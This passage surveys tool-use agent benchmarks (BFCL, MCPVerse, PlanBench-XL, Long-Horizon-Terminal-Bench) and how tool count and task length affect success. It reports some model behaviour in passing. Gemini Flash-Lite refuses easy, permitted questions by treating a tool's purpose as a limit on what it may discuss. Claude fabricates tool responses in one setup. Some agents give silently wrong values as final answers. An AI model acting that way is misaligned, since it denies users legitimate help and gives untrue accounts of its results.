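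The suites did show that models of 2023 wrote single calls badly from memory and well from the right documentation. The clearest evidence comes from Qin and colleagues, who reran APIBench with a version of Gorilla trained to read documentation. When given the one document that a keyword search had returned, it got 16% of calls right on Hugging Face, 50% on TorchHub and 42% on TensorFlow Hub. With the correct document, it got 89%, 93% and 94%. The wrong document can even be worse than none. Patil and colleagues found that a version of Gorilla trained without documents became much less accurate when given the results of an imperfect search.

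Filling in arguments was therefore nearly solved for this kind of call, but finding the right tool was still difficult. The arguments in APIBench are easy because the model can copy the repository and model name from the document. Wrong arguments remained a common cause of failure in benchmarks like τ-bench, where the agent has to work them out from a conversation.

Results on these suites are a poor guide to performance on long tasks. An APIBench task ends after one call, and MetaTool and UltraTool don't execute any calls, so errors can't carry forward from one call to the next. API-Bank runs its calls and checks their effects, but its dialogues are short. ToolBench comes closest to testing long tasks, with about four calls to live services per request, but it has no recorded answers to check against. Qin and colleagues considered fixed reference solutions infeasible because the services'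 responses change over time and a request can have any number of valid solutions.

### BFCL: from matching calls to checking state

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), from the group that made Gorilla, began as a test of single calls and has changed several times since. *Hephaestus* (2025) describes the early version as having 2,000 items, each consisting of a question, functions and an answer. Every question comes with its own functions, so the model doesn't have to search a library. Some questions need one call, some need several at once, and some need no call because none of the functions fits.

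BFCL also compares syntax trees. According to *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), its scorer accepts arguments in any order and tolerates differences in formatting, but is strict about data types. For example, a call that sets a promotion's discount to 15 and its minimum quantity to 2 would match with the two arguments in either order. If the model wrote the quantity as the text "2" instead of a number, the call would fail, although many real services would accept it.

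The second version added questions contributed by users, and the third added conversations. *LoopTool* (2025) counts 3,951 single-turn items and 1,000 multi-turn ones in version 3. In the multi-turn items, the calls run, and after each turn a program compares the state of the system behind the tools with the expected state, so a different route to the same result can still pass. Some of the conversations lack a function the model needs, and others have a very long context. *On Generalization in Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) criticises version 3 for relying heavily on syntax trees. The criticism is fair for the single-turn items, which make up four-fifths of the total, but not for the conversations.

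Version 4, the latest, dates from July 2025 and adds tests of web search and memory. In its reweighted overall score, web search and memory together count for 40%, multi-turn conversations for 30%, single calls (once the whole benchmark) for 20%, and recognising that no function fits for 10%. LLM Reference's *BFCL* page copies the following results, all percentages, from the official leaderboard, which was last updated in April 2026.

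| Model | Overall | Single calls, written by experts | Single calls, from users | Multi-turn | Web search | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 72 | 88 | 81 | 68 | 78 | 56 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (reasoning) | 70 | 88 | 78 | 59 | 83 | 54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56 | 82 | 70 | 28 | 76 | 46 |
| Qwen3-235B | 52 | 90 | 79 | 45 | 51 | 19 |
| Nanbeige4-3B | 51 | 82 | 79 | 51 | 22 | 37 |

The best overall score on the page is 77.5%. The five models in the table are within nine points of each other on the expert-written single calls but 40 points apart on conversations. Qwen3-235B is the best at single calls and the worst at memory. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) had already concluded in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that leading models excel at single-turn calls, while memory and long-horizon reasoning remain open problems. *Agent-Reflex* (October 2026) still values the benchmark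 for this contrast, noting that a model can be close to the ceiling on the expert-written calls and fail the conversations.

The multi-turn scores need some caution. Nanbeige4-3B has only about three billion parameters, yet it beats GPT-5.2 by 23 points. It is unlikely to be the better agent, and the settings under which GPT-5.2 ran may explain the gap. Version 4 can also be difficult to run independently. In late 2025, *Close the Loop* (2025) reported that technical problems had produced zeros on all the newly added items, so it used version 3 instead.

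Success in one benchmark's conversations does not always carry over to another's. Kolibri-1, which solved nearly all of τ²-bench's telecom tasks, scored 39.8% on the multi-turn part of BFCL version 3, according to Aleph Alpha's own figures. BFCL checks the state after every turn rather than only at the end, so an agent has less chance to correct a mistake later.

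## Does a larger tool library make a task harder?

A larger tool library sometimes makes a task harder, but its size is rarely the reason. When several research groups gave models the same tasks with different sets of tools, extra tools lowered the score in some experiments, made little difference in others and occasionally raised it. Part of the confusion arises because "action-space size" can refer to four different quantities.

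### Four quantities with one name

Suppose an online shop's software has 1,000 tools, and a seller asks an agent to create a promotion. A search program shows the agent 20 of them. Three look suitable, create_promotion, create_coupon and create_price_rule, and the first is the right one. The create_promotion tool takes a discount from 1% to 99%, a minimum quantity from 1 to 10, a start date within the next year and a length of up to 90 days.

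| Quantity | In the example |
|---|---|
| Tools in the library | 1,000 |
| Visible tools | 20 |
| Tools similar enough to be confused | 3 |
| Possible calls to the right tool | 99 × 10 × 365 × 90, or about 32.5 million |

These quantities can change independently. If the shop adds 500 payroll tools, the library grows by half, but the agent's choice stays the same as long as the search program leaves them out. Adding a single tool called create_discount hardly changes the library's size, but may give the agent four plausible candidates instead of three. Neither change affects the 32.5 million possible calls to create_promotion, of which the seller wants only one.

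*MCPToolBench++* (Fan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 4,000 MCP servers, but its 1,509 questions use only 87 tools. The finance category has one tool and the file category has 11, yet finance was much harder. Five models passed 82–89% of the file questions and only 23–29% of the finance questions.

There was only one finance tool, so the models can't have failed by picking the wrong one. Some failures came from wrong arguments, since the models had to supply stock codes such as 9988 for Alibaba in Hong Kong. But 72–75% of the finance calls matched the reference, so most failures probably happened after the model wrote a correct call, for example because the live service returned an error.

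Filling in the arguments can make a task hard even when there is only one tool. *Mem2ActBench* (2026), a test of long-term memory, includes a condition with a single candidate tool. The agent selected that tool 94.5% of the time but got the tool and all its arguments right in only 18% of cases.

### A tiny library with unlimited actions

Many coding and terminal benchmarks give the agent a command line, which is a single tool that runs whatever text the agent sends it. This is the smallest possible library by number of tools, but it accepts a huge number of inputs. A keyboard has 95 printable characters, counting the space, so there are about 4 × 10³⁹ possible inputs of 20 characters. Most are nonsense, but the useful ones can search files, install software or run a program that the agent has just written.

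In practice, every program on the machine works like a tool. The agent knows these programs from its training or from their manuals, so the prompt doesn't need to describe them. In a count of tool choices, running the wrong program appears as the right tool with a wrong argument.

Desktop benchmarks have the same problem. OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary office and programming software, originally offered 11 basic actions, such as click, drag and type. On a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a click alone has about two million possible targets.

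Even the number of calls depends on how the agent calls its tools. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* described a feature that lets a model write a short program to call its tools. In one example, a manager wants to know which of 20 team members exceeded their travel budget. An agent calling tools one at a time would make 20 requests for expenses and read more than 2,000 expense items. With the feature, it writes one program that makes the same requests, adds up the expenses and returns only the names and amounts of those who overspent. A benchmark could count the program as one call or more than 20.

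### MCPVerse: the same tasks with up to 552 tools

To find out whether extra tools make a task harder, researchers have to vary the available tools while keeping the tasks the same. *MCPVerse* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this with 250 tasks and 552 working tools from 65 MCP servers. The tasks include looking up flights, querying databases and editing files. A language model judged the written answers, and scripts checked any changes to files.

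Each model was tested in up to three conditions. In the smallest, it had only the servers that the task's human author had marked as necessary. In the middle condition, it had more than 220 tools, enough to cover all the tasks. In the largest, it had every available tool. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Model | Necessary servers only | 220+ tools | 550+ tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.3 | 62.4 | 44.2 |
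| GLM-4.5 | 55.0 | 59.1 | not run |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 44.8 | 53.2 | 31.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.6 | 52.1 | not run |

Lei and colleagues count the first three models as improving in the middle condition, though Claude's change is too small to be meaningful. Qwen and GLM gained most on the hardest tasks, which usually take more than five steps. On these tasks, Qwen rose from 27% to 44% and GLM from 36% to 49%.

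Extra tools can help by giving an agent another way to finish a task when its first attempt fails. In one task, with only the necessary servers, Claude called a data-viewing tool with an argument of the wrong type, got an authorisation error and gave up. In the middle condition, with more tools available, it made the same mistake but switched to a general tool for fetching web pages and finished the task. The "necessary" tools were enough for the human author's solution, but they offered few alternatives after a mistake.

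Some of the largest drops in the study are weak evidence of how the number of tools affects performance. GPT-5 fell from 68.1% to 23.4% in the middle condition, but its interface accepted at most 128 tools, so Lei and colleagues pasted the tool descriptions into the prompt as text and asked the model to write its calls in a special format. When they did the same with Claude, its score in the middle condition fell from 62.4% to 15.1% with the same tools, largely because it made up tool responses.

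### OSWorld-MCP: tools offered and tools needed

*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) added 158 tools to OSWorld's desktop tasks. At every step, the agent can call a tool or use the mouse and keyboard. For example, it can install an extension in a code editor by clicking through at least four steps or by making one tool call. The paper reports that tasks get harder as the number of available tools rises, which seems to contradict MCPVerse.

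However, they use "available" to mean useful. They worked out which tools would speed up each task, grouped the tasks by the number of such tools, and compared Claude Sonnet 4's results across the groups. Its success rate also tended to fall as that number rose when it had no tools and could only click and type. The tasks with a larger number of useful tools were therefore harder to begin with, and the tools made them easier. On tasks that called for four rounds of tool use, Claude succeeded 16.7% of the time with tools and never without them.

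*TRAJECT-Bench* (2025) similarly found that accuracy fell as the reference solution used more tools, most steeply between three and five. This result concerns how many tools a task needs, not how many the agent is shown.

Jia and colleagues also ran a test that does resemble MCPVerse. Normally a filter shows the agent only the tools for the application it is using. Without the filter, Gemini 2.5 Pro saw all 158 tools, and its success rate fell from 20.5% to 15.5%. It also used tools successfully on fewer of the tasks where they would have helped. Its success rate was still about twice the 7.4% it achieved with no tools. Some of the drop may be noise, since shuffling the order of the tool descriptions raised the score by 2.2 points.

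Gemini 2.5 Pro also did slightly worse with the longer tool list in MCPVerse, falling from 48.7% to 45.3%. The models that improved in MCPVerse may have done so because the extra tools gave them a second way to complete the task. An agent in OSWorld-MCP always has a second way, because it can go back to using the mouse and keyboard, so extra tools add less. Neither paper tests this explanation directly.

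### Long descriptions

MCPVerse's largest condition was hard partly because of the amount of text. The descriptions of all 552 tools came to about 147,000 tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads text), and Claude Sonnet 4 could take in only 200,000. The number of tools does not reliably predict the length of their descriptions, as the next table shows. The table includes an agent test from *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) and *ComplexMCP*, a set of simulated office, shopping and finance applications by Li, Yang and colleagues (2026).

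| Collection | Tools | Tokens of description | Tokens per tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* | 29 | about 2,000 | 70 |
| ComplexMCP | 315 | about 30,000 | 95 |
| MCPVerse | 552 | about 147,000 | 270 |
| Five MCP servers in Anthropic's example | 58 | about 55,000 | 950 |

Li and colleagues gave four models the same 47 ComplexMCP tasks and raised the number of irrelevant tools from zero to the full set. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 largely kept their scores, while the older GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored much lower once they had more than 300 tools to choose from. Shorter tool descriptions may be one reason the stronger models coped well. The 58 tools in Anthropic's example take up almost twice as much text as ComplexMCP's 315.

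### Similar tools

A model can usually ignore tools unrelated to the task, but it has more trouble with tools that almost do the job. *Mem2ActBench* tested this by adding four wrong tools to the right one. When the wrong tools were random, the agent picked the right one 93.5% of the time, about as often as when it had no alternative. When they were the most similar tools in the library, it picked the right one only 69.75% of the time. Choosing among five similar tools can therefore be harder than choosing from a much longer list of unrelated ones.

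Adding similar tools hurts a model less when it can solve the task without tools. *ToolMATH* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) turned the steps of worked mathematics problems into tools, then added up to 50 wrong tools at five levels of similarity to the right ones. GPT-4o-mini solved 88% of two-step problems and 60% of six-step problems with only the right tools, and 88% and 59% with 50 of the most similar wrong tools added. Choi and colleagues conclude that the number of steps matters most and that similar tools make long problems harder still. At least for this model, the results support the first conclusion much better than the second. But GPT-4o-mini also solved 88% of the two-step problems with no tools, so a confusing list was unlikely to lower its score on them.

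Adding even one tool can make models answer easy questions incorrectly. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 easy questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun, and the models answered 98.2% correctly. Paturi and colleagues then added a single tool that was related to the topic but not useful for answering the question, such as one that looks up astronomical data, and the share of correct answers fell to 63.5%.

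Grok 4.1 Fast answered every question correctly with the tool present, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 23.4%. Flash-Lite called the unnecessary tool in only 7.8% of trials, so most of its failures had another cause. When asked about the instrument that measures wind speed, for example, it replied that it could only provide weather information. It apparently treated the tool's purpose as a limit on what it was allowed to discuss. Adding one sentence about the tool's scope to its instructions raised its score to 64.4%.

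### Shorter lists can leave out the right tool

Showing the model fewer tools can reduce any problems a long list causes, but only if the shorter list still contains the tools the model needs. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) tested several ways of shortening a list of 100 tools on 102 tasks involving calendars, email and files. Four models succeeded on 83% of attempts when shown all 100 tools, but on only 61% when shown just the five whose descriptions shared the most words with the task.

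A task's first step may not resemble the request. To move a dentist appointment to 4 PM, an agent first has to search the calendar for the appointment's ID. Tools for creating or deleting events match the request as well as the search tool does, but they can't find the ID.

Babu and Iyer's own method uses a record of what each tool needs and produces. A program searches for the shortest series of tools that leads from what the agent already knows to the goal, and it shows the model only the next tool. Success rose to 99%. This is closer to an upper limit than to a fair test of tool choice, since the program chooses the tool and the model only fills in the arguments. The benefit also depended on the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku improved from 48% to 94%, while Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded every time even with all 100 tools in view.

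ComplexMCP shows the same weakness on longer tasks. Gemini 3 Flash completed 55% of them when it saw every tool, 37% when it could search for tools as it worked, and 13% when it saw only the 30 tools that best matched the request. Many of the necessary tools are ones a request would never mention. Before sending a message, for instance, an agent may have to speed up the network connection and unblock the recipient. A model can notice such tools in a full list, but it has to think of them before it can search for them.

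A bigger library also makes the right tool harder to find. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) found that expanding a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500 did not consistently improve results and sometimes made them worse. Near-duplicates, such as two thermodynamic calculators with slightly different assumptions, pushed the right tool out of the search results.

### Developers' tests of tool search

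Anthropic and OpenAI have both built tool search into their products. The model starts with little more than a search function and loads a tool's full description when it needs it. In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, this cut the context used before any work began from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700, including the descriptions of the three to five tools the model had looked up. Accuracy on Anthropic's internal tests rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Claude Opus 4.5.

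For *Introducing GPT-5.4* (March 2026), OpenAI ran 250 MCP-Atlas tasks with all 36 servers switched on, instead of the short list that the benchmark normally provides for each task. Tool search reduced total token use by 47%, and accuracy stayed the same. OpenAI's token figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's, because Anthropic measured the context at the start and OpenAI measured the whole task.

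Claude Opus 4 gained 25 points from tool search in Anthropic's test but lost 16 in ComplexMCP, where its success rate fell from 42% to 26%. One likely reason is that ComplexMCP's tool descriptions are short, so hiding them saves less context. Another is that its tasks have prerequisites requiring tools that the request doesn't hint at. Anthropic describes its own tasks only as "MCP evaluations", so it isn't clear how often they required such tools. The search programs may also have differed in quality.

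Newer models seem to need less help with long tool lists. Tool search produced a gain of 25 points for Opus 4, under nine points for Opus 4.5 and none for GPT-5.4, although OpenAI used different tasks. Cost is still a good reason to use tool search. Anthropic's documentation page *Tool search tool* now lists the feature as generally available, including for Claude Fable 5.

### Which size to report

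The most informative figure is the number of tools visible at each step, together with the length of their descriptions in tokens. The size of the library matters only if the agent has to search it. A command line counts as one tool, but that count isn't useful, and a description of the installed software and permitted commands would be more informative.

Similarity between tools is harder to quantify because there is no agreed point at which two tools become easy to confuse. Designers can instead measure its effect by replacing random wrong tools with similar ones, as *Mem2ActBench* does.

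A benchmark can also run every task a second time with only the necessary tools, which separates the effect of a long tool list from the difficulty of the tasks. On MCPVerse, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 44.2% with all the tools and 62.3% with only the necessary servers. The longer list therefore accounts for about 18 points of its shortfall from 100%, and the other 38 points were lost even without the extra tools.

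## What changes when a task needs many steps?

Task length may explain some of the agent failures that a crowded tool list does not. Each extra step is another chance to make a mistake, and later steps often depend on earlier ones. The harm depends largely on whether the agent can repair its mistakes.

### Four units of length

Benchmark designers measure the horizon of a task in four main units:

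- Tool calls are the calls an agent actually made.
- Turns are all the model's responses, which can include messages, searches for tools and the final answer as well as tool calls.
- The shortest solution is the smallest number of tool calls that can solve the task.
- Human working time is how long an expert would need.

Whether a task counts as long depends on whether length is measured by the calls in its shortest solution or by the turns an agent takes. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains online-shop tasks whose shortest solutions take five to nine calls, so they are short by the ten-step cut-off that Wei and colleagues use. Liu and colleagues call them long because they set the threshold at about 25 turns, and the ten models they tested averaged 25.7. Averages for individual models ranged from 10.8 turns for GPT-5.4 Mini to 57.9 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the most successful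 model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 19.6. Turn counts therefore depend partly on the agent, since they rise when it is inefficient and fall when it gives up early.

Researchers use "long-horizon" for tasks of very different lengths, even when they all measure length in tool calls. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe long-horizon tasks as taking dozens of calls, but they study them with TravelPlanner, a trip-planning benchmark with six tools, and the successful runs they collected for training averaged 9.2 calls. In *UltraHorizon*, where agents have to discover the hidden rules of an environment, runs average more than 60 calls in the standard version and more than 400 in the heaviest.

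METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. A model's "time horizon" is the time an expert would need for tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, often 50%. A review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives the example of speeding up a Python program with a graphics processor, which takes a specialist about eight hours. An agent might do the same job in a few calls that each write a lot of code, or in hundreds of small ones. Human time allows comparisons between tasks with completely different tools, but it doesn't measure how many chances the agent had to make a mistake.

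### The compounding model

Suppose an agent has the same probability p of getting each step right, whatever happened before, and a single wrong step ruins the task. Its chance of completing t steps is then

success = p^t

With 95% success per step, an agent completes 20 steps 0.95²⁰ = 36% of the time. The length H at which success falls to some level s comes from solving p^H = s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

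*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that small gains in accuracy matter more than they seem to.

| Success per step | Success on 20 steps | Number of steps at which success drops below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 7 |
| 95% | 36% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 90% | 139 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 |

Raising an agent's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of the tasks it can handle, even though the gain looks trivial on a test of single steps.

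The model leaves out repairs. If the agent notices and fixes a share q of its errors before they do any harm, the chance that a step leaves no lasting error rises from p to p + (1 − p)q. If the agent repairs half of its errors, a 95% chance per step becomes 97.5%, and the chance of success on 20 steps rises from 36% to 60%. This estimate is still optimistic, because repairs take extra steps and some actions can't be undone.

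The model also assumes that every step matters. In τ-bench, an agent that looks up the wrong order can still look up the right one next. If only ten of the 20 steps can ruin the task, the success rate is 0.95¹⁰, which is also about 60%. The final score alone doesn't distinguish an agent that repaired half its errors from one that made half of them on steps that couldn't ruin the task.

Independence is the most doubtful assumption. If half of all tasks are easy, with 100% success per step, and half are hard, with 90%, the average at the first step is still 95%. But the agent completes 56% of the 20-step tasks instead of 36%, because its errors are concentrated in the hard ones. Wu and colleagues' figures show a similar pattern. A TravelPlanner itinerary has to meet common-sense rules and the customer's own requirements, such as a budget. One small model, trained on successful runs, met all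 the common-sense rules in 33.1% of its plans and all the customer's requirements in 31.3%. If these were independent, about 10% of plans would meet both, but 19.7% did.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks also makes the failure rate appear to fall over time, since agents tend to fail the hard tasks early, leaving the easy ones. *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks*, a post by a researcher who worked on METR's time horizons, reports that a failure rate that can change over time, fitted to METR's data, goes down as a task goes on. The mixture of tasks may explain this. The post warns against assuming that an agent's steps are proportional to the time a human would take and then applying a constant failure rate. It also notes that models have different time horizons in different fields, which a simple compounding model can't explain.

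### Adding numbers for hundreds of steps

To test whether accuracy stays constant, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a list that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" stands for 37 and "chair" for −12, the correct totals after those two turns are 37 and 25.

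All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce the same result, but Qwen3-32B started close to 100%, so its accuracy must have fallen. Sinha and colleagues confirmed this by checking each addition separately. They counted an addition as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

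Sinha and colleagues tested whether the decline came from the growing length of the input or from the mistakes in it by replacing the model's earlier answers with ones they had written. When all these answers were correct, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers grew, an effect they call self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text plausibly tends to continue a record full of errors with more errors. Larger models handled long inputs better, but their own earlier mistakes still made them less accurate.

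Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were correct. Deleting all but the latest turns also helped models that didn't reason, though this only works when the agent no longer needs the older information. Telling models to check their previous answers worked less well, partly because the checks filled up the context and contained mistakes.

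Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a reasoning model could do in a single turn with at least 80% success. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. By the compounding formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to roughly one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. An agent of 2025 could have completed very long tasks if they consisted only of such steps, but a real agent also has to decide what the next step is.

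Evidence of self-conditioning is weaker in realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues searched other researchers' notes on failed runs for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes, and found this in about 48% of failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant products. But an agent can get stuck like this for other reasons, such as not knowing a better search.

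Avoiding errors and repairing them seem to be partly separate skills. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Schweim and Ahmad, 2026) tested models on chains of tasks with checkable answers. GPT-5 completed the longest chains and recovered from errors most often, but some smaller models were good at recovering even though they completed only moderately long chains.

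### PlanBench-XL: finding a path through 1,665 tools

PlanBench-XL gives agents long tasks and requires them to search for tools. It defines 56 types of information that a shop might hold, such as an order ID or a refund status. Each tool takes one to five types as input and returns one. For example, a tool might take a product name and a store name and return whether the item is in stock. GPT-5.2 proposed the types and tools and filtered out unrealistic or redundant ones.

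Only 185 of the 1,665 tools work normally. Each has five noisy variants, 925 in all, whose descriptions list a defect such as outdated data. The remaining 555 tools are replacements, three for each working tool, used in a separate experiment with broken tools. Only 1,110 tools can therefore appear in the standard test.

A task specifies the types of information the agent starts with and the type it has to find. The agent can use a tool once it has all the types the tool needs as input, and the tool's output type is then added to what the agent has. The task is solved when the agent has the target type. A program used these rules to find every solution to each task, and Liu and colleagues kept 327 tasks that need at least five different tools.

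In the first task, the accounting team has only the ID of a delivery attempt and wants to know which account paid for the purchase. One solution takes eight calls:

| Call | The agent has | The tool returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | delivery attempt dla_15001 | shipment shp_14001 |
| 2 | shipment | order ord_7001 |
| 3 | order | return request rrq_16001 |
| 4 | return request | return review raud_17001 |
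| 5 | return review | refund ref_18001 |
| 6 | refund | payment authorisation auth_11001 |
| 7 | payment authorisation | payment attempt pi_10001 |
| 8 | payment attempt | account acct_tok_4242 |

The request doesn't mention a return or a refund, so the agent has to discover that these connect the order to the payment. The task is very different from the adding test, where the model knew every step in advance. It also differs from the water-bottle promotion in SLATE, which comes with a plan in words.

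The agent finds tools through a search program called a retriever. The agent can search by the information it has, the information it wants, or both. The retriever matches the request to the most similar of the 56 types. It then returns every working tool with the right inputs or outputs, mixed with noisy variants, up to a total of 30. If no single tool fits, it reports that the agent may need an intermediate step. Any tool the agent has found remains available for the rest of the task.

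Each search, tool call or answer takes one turn, and the agent has 100 turns. To pass, it must give the recorded answer and have obtained that type of information from a working tool. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was looking for the payment method used in a purchase. It found the customer's default payment method instead, which had the same ID, and failed despite giving the correct answer. This seems fair, because the same reasoning would give a wrong answer for a customer who had paid another way.

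The table shows results for seven of the ten models in the standard test.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average turns | Searches per tool call | Invalid calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.06% | 19.6 | 1.6 | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.08% | 31.4 | 2.8 | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.19% | 57.9 | 10.4 | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.90% | 22.9 | 2.7 | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.96% | 19.1 | 2.2 | 21.5% |
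| GPT-5.4 Mini | 3.07% | 10.8 | 2.0 | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 25.7 | 0.2 | 6.1% |

The compounding model doesn't fully explain Qwen3-8B's score of zero. Liu and colleagues also gave Qwen3-8B 185 tasks that each needed a single tool, and it solved 86% of them. If longer tasks were just a series of such steps, it should have solved about 47% of the five-call tasks and 26% of the nine-call ones. But a single-tool task provides both the starting information and the goal, while a longer one also requires the agent to work out the goals in between, which Qwen3-8B appears to have been unable to do.

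Models that more often searched backwards from the information the task required tended to do better. Weak models mostly searched forwards from the information they already had, which gives many possible next steps but little indication of which ones lead to the goal. With only ten models, it's hard to tell whether searching backwards causes success or is something better models do.

### When tools break

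In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues blocked some of the tools that led to a solution. When the agent's search would have found a blocked tool, it returned three replacements instead. One gave an error message when called. Another returned a wrong value without an error message, such as a refund status of "tuna". The third did something related but different, and its description made this clear. Every task still had at least one solution.

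GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 51.90% to about 30% when only one solution was left, and to 11.36% when that solution was the longest. Other models also did much worse with the longest solution than with the shortest. This is good evidence that length itself matters, because the questions were the same and each had only one solution left in both cases. Comparing short tasks with long ones is less conclusive, since the long ones may be harder in other ways.

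To compare the three kinds of failure, Liu and colleagues blocked the same tools each time and changed only how the replacements behaved. Silent failures lowered success the most for every model they compared. An agent that gets an error message can see that it still lacks the information, and agents never passed an error message on as a value in a later call. After silent failures, they passed on the wrong value in 42.2% of cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 55.9%. An agent's next calls could then look sensible while leading it further from the answer. Models rarely called the tools that did something different, which made up at most 3% of the replacements they called.

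In one run, GPT-5.4 had found the right payment method and needed only the account number. The first tool it tried returned a message that it was temporarily unavailable. A similar tool returned "aaabbbundefined", and GPT-5.4 gave this as its final answer. Many of the benchmark's wrong values are this obvious. If a real tool silently returned another customer's account number, the mistake would be much harder to catch.

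Liu and colleagues found that extra attempts helped little. Whenever an agent was about to finish with a wrong answer, they told it to keep exploring, up to five times per task. Most models improved by less than five percentage points, even though the instruction in effect revealed that their answer was wrong.

### Losing the path after a good start

Most failed runs in the standard test made progress at first. Liu and colleagues counted a call as progress if it produced new information that at least one solution needed. In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures, the agent made some progress, then made a call that didn't help, and never made progress again. The figure for Gemini 3.5 Flash was 71.3%.

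In failed runs, 78.0% of the unhelpful calls came after the agent had already found at least one tool that would have brought it closer to the answer. About three-quarters of the unhelpful calls used tools from recent searches, while the useful alternative was often more than two searches old. Forgetting doesn't fully explain the failures, because in 42.5% of cases a useful tool turned up again in a recent search after the agent had stopped making progress, and the run still failed.

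This makes PlanBench-XL partly a test of choosing among tools the agent has already seen, even though its main feature is a large library that agents have to search. A better search program would not fix a failure in which the right tool was already available. Liu and colleagues also conclude that agents rarely recover from a wrong turn, because agents made further progress after an unhelpful call in only 3.0% of failures across four models. But that figure leaves out the runs in which an agent recovered and solved the task, so it is weaker evidence of how often agents recover.

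Models also failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 gave up in 77.3% of the failures that weren't caused by formatting problems, although its instructions said that every task had a solution. Gemini 3.5 Flash usually searched until it ran out of turns. Llama-3.3-70B answered with a wrong value in 81.7% of its failures. These all count equally as failures, but for an accounting team, a wrong account number would be worse than no answer.

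### Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench: many steps with one terminal

A task can also be long when there is no tool library to search. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 46 projects that the agent must complete using only a terminal. Its first version appeared in July 2026, and the results here come from the October revision. Tasks include reproducing experiments, playing games and repairing software that detects floods in satellite images. Many start with a project that Li and colleagues deliberately broke. The agent can run a few simple tests, but most of the score depends on hidden tests with harder inputs, such as renamed fields or missing values.

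A program checks the finished work and gives each part of the task a score r_k between 0 and 1. The total is a weighted average:

R = Σ w_k r_k / Σ w_k

If a task has four equally important parts, an agent that finishes three and gets halfway through the fourth scores 0.875. Li and colleagues count a task as solved at 0.95 or above.

Grok 4.5 did best of the 17 models, solving 13 of the 46 tasks (28.3%). GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 each solved 15.2%, and the average was 6.4%. With a threshold of 1, Grok 4.5 dropped to 19.6% and ten models solved no tasks. Runs averaged 239 rounds of commands and responses and 88.9 minutes, close to the 90-minute limit.

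Partial credit shows how much work a pass rate would miss. Of the 782 runs, 50 passed, 241 scored below 0.05, and the other 491 scored in between. *LongCLI-Bench* (2026) introduced another set of long programming tasks. It criticises Terminal-Bench, an earlier benchmark with shorter tasks, for lacking scores detailed enough to show why an agent failed.

The time limit ended 79% of the 660 failed runs that Li and colleagues classified. The benchmark therefore tests speed as well as ability, and slow responses from a provider could lower a model's score. More time would probably help, but many of these runs were far from finished. For each model, the runs that timed out had an average score between 0.10 and 0.35.

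In another 124 runs, the agent stopped before the time was up without having solved the task. Li and colleagues call 14 of these "false finishes", because the agent had already scored at least 0.75. They conclude that agents overestimate how much they have completed. But half of the 14 come from a single legal task, on which seven different models stopped with scores between 0.80 and 0.87. Since their scores were so close, the models may all have missed the same requirement, perhaps because it was hard to spot.

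Agents do far better on shorter terminal tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 78.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, about five times its score on Li and colleagues' benchmark with the same harness. Li and colleagues also adjusted their tasks until they were challenging for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so length isn't the only difference between the benchmarks.

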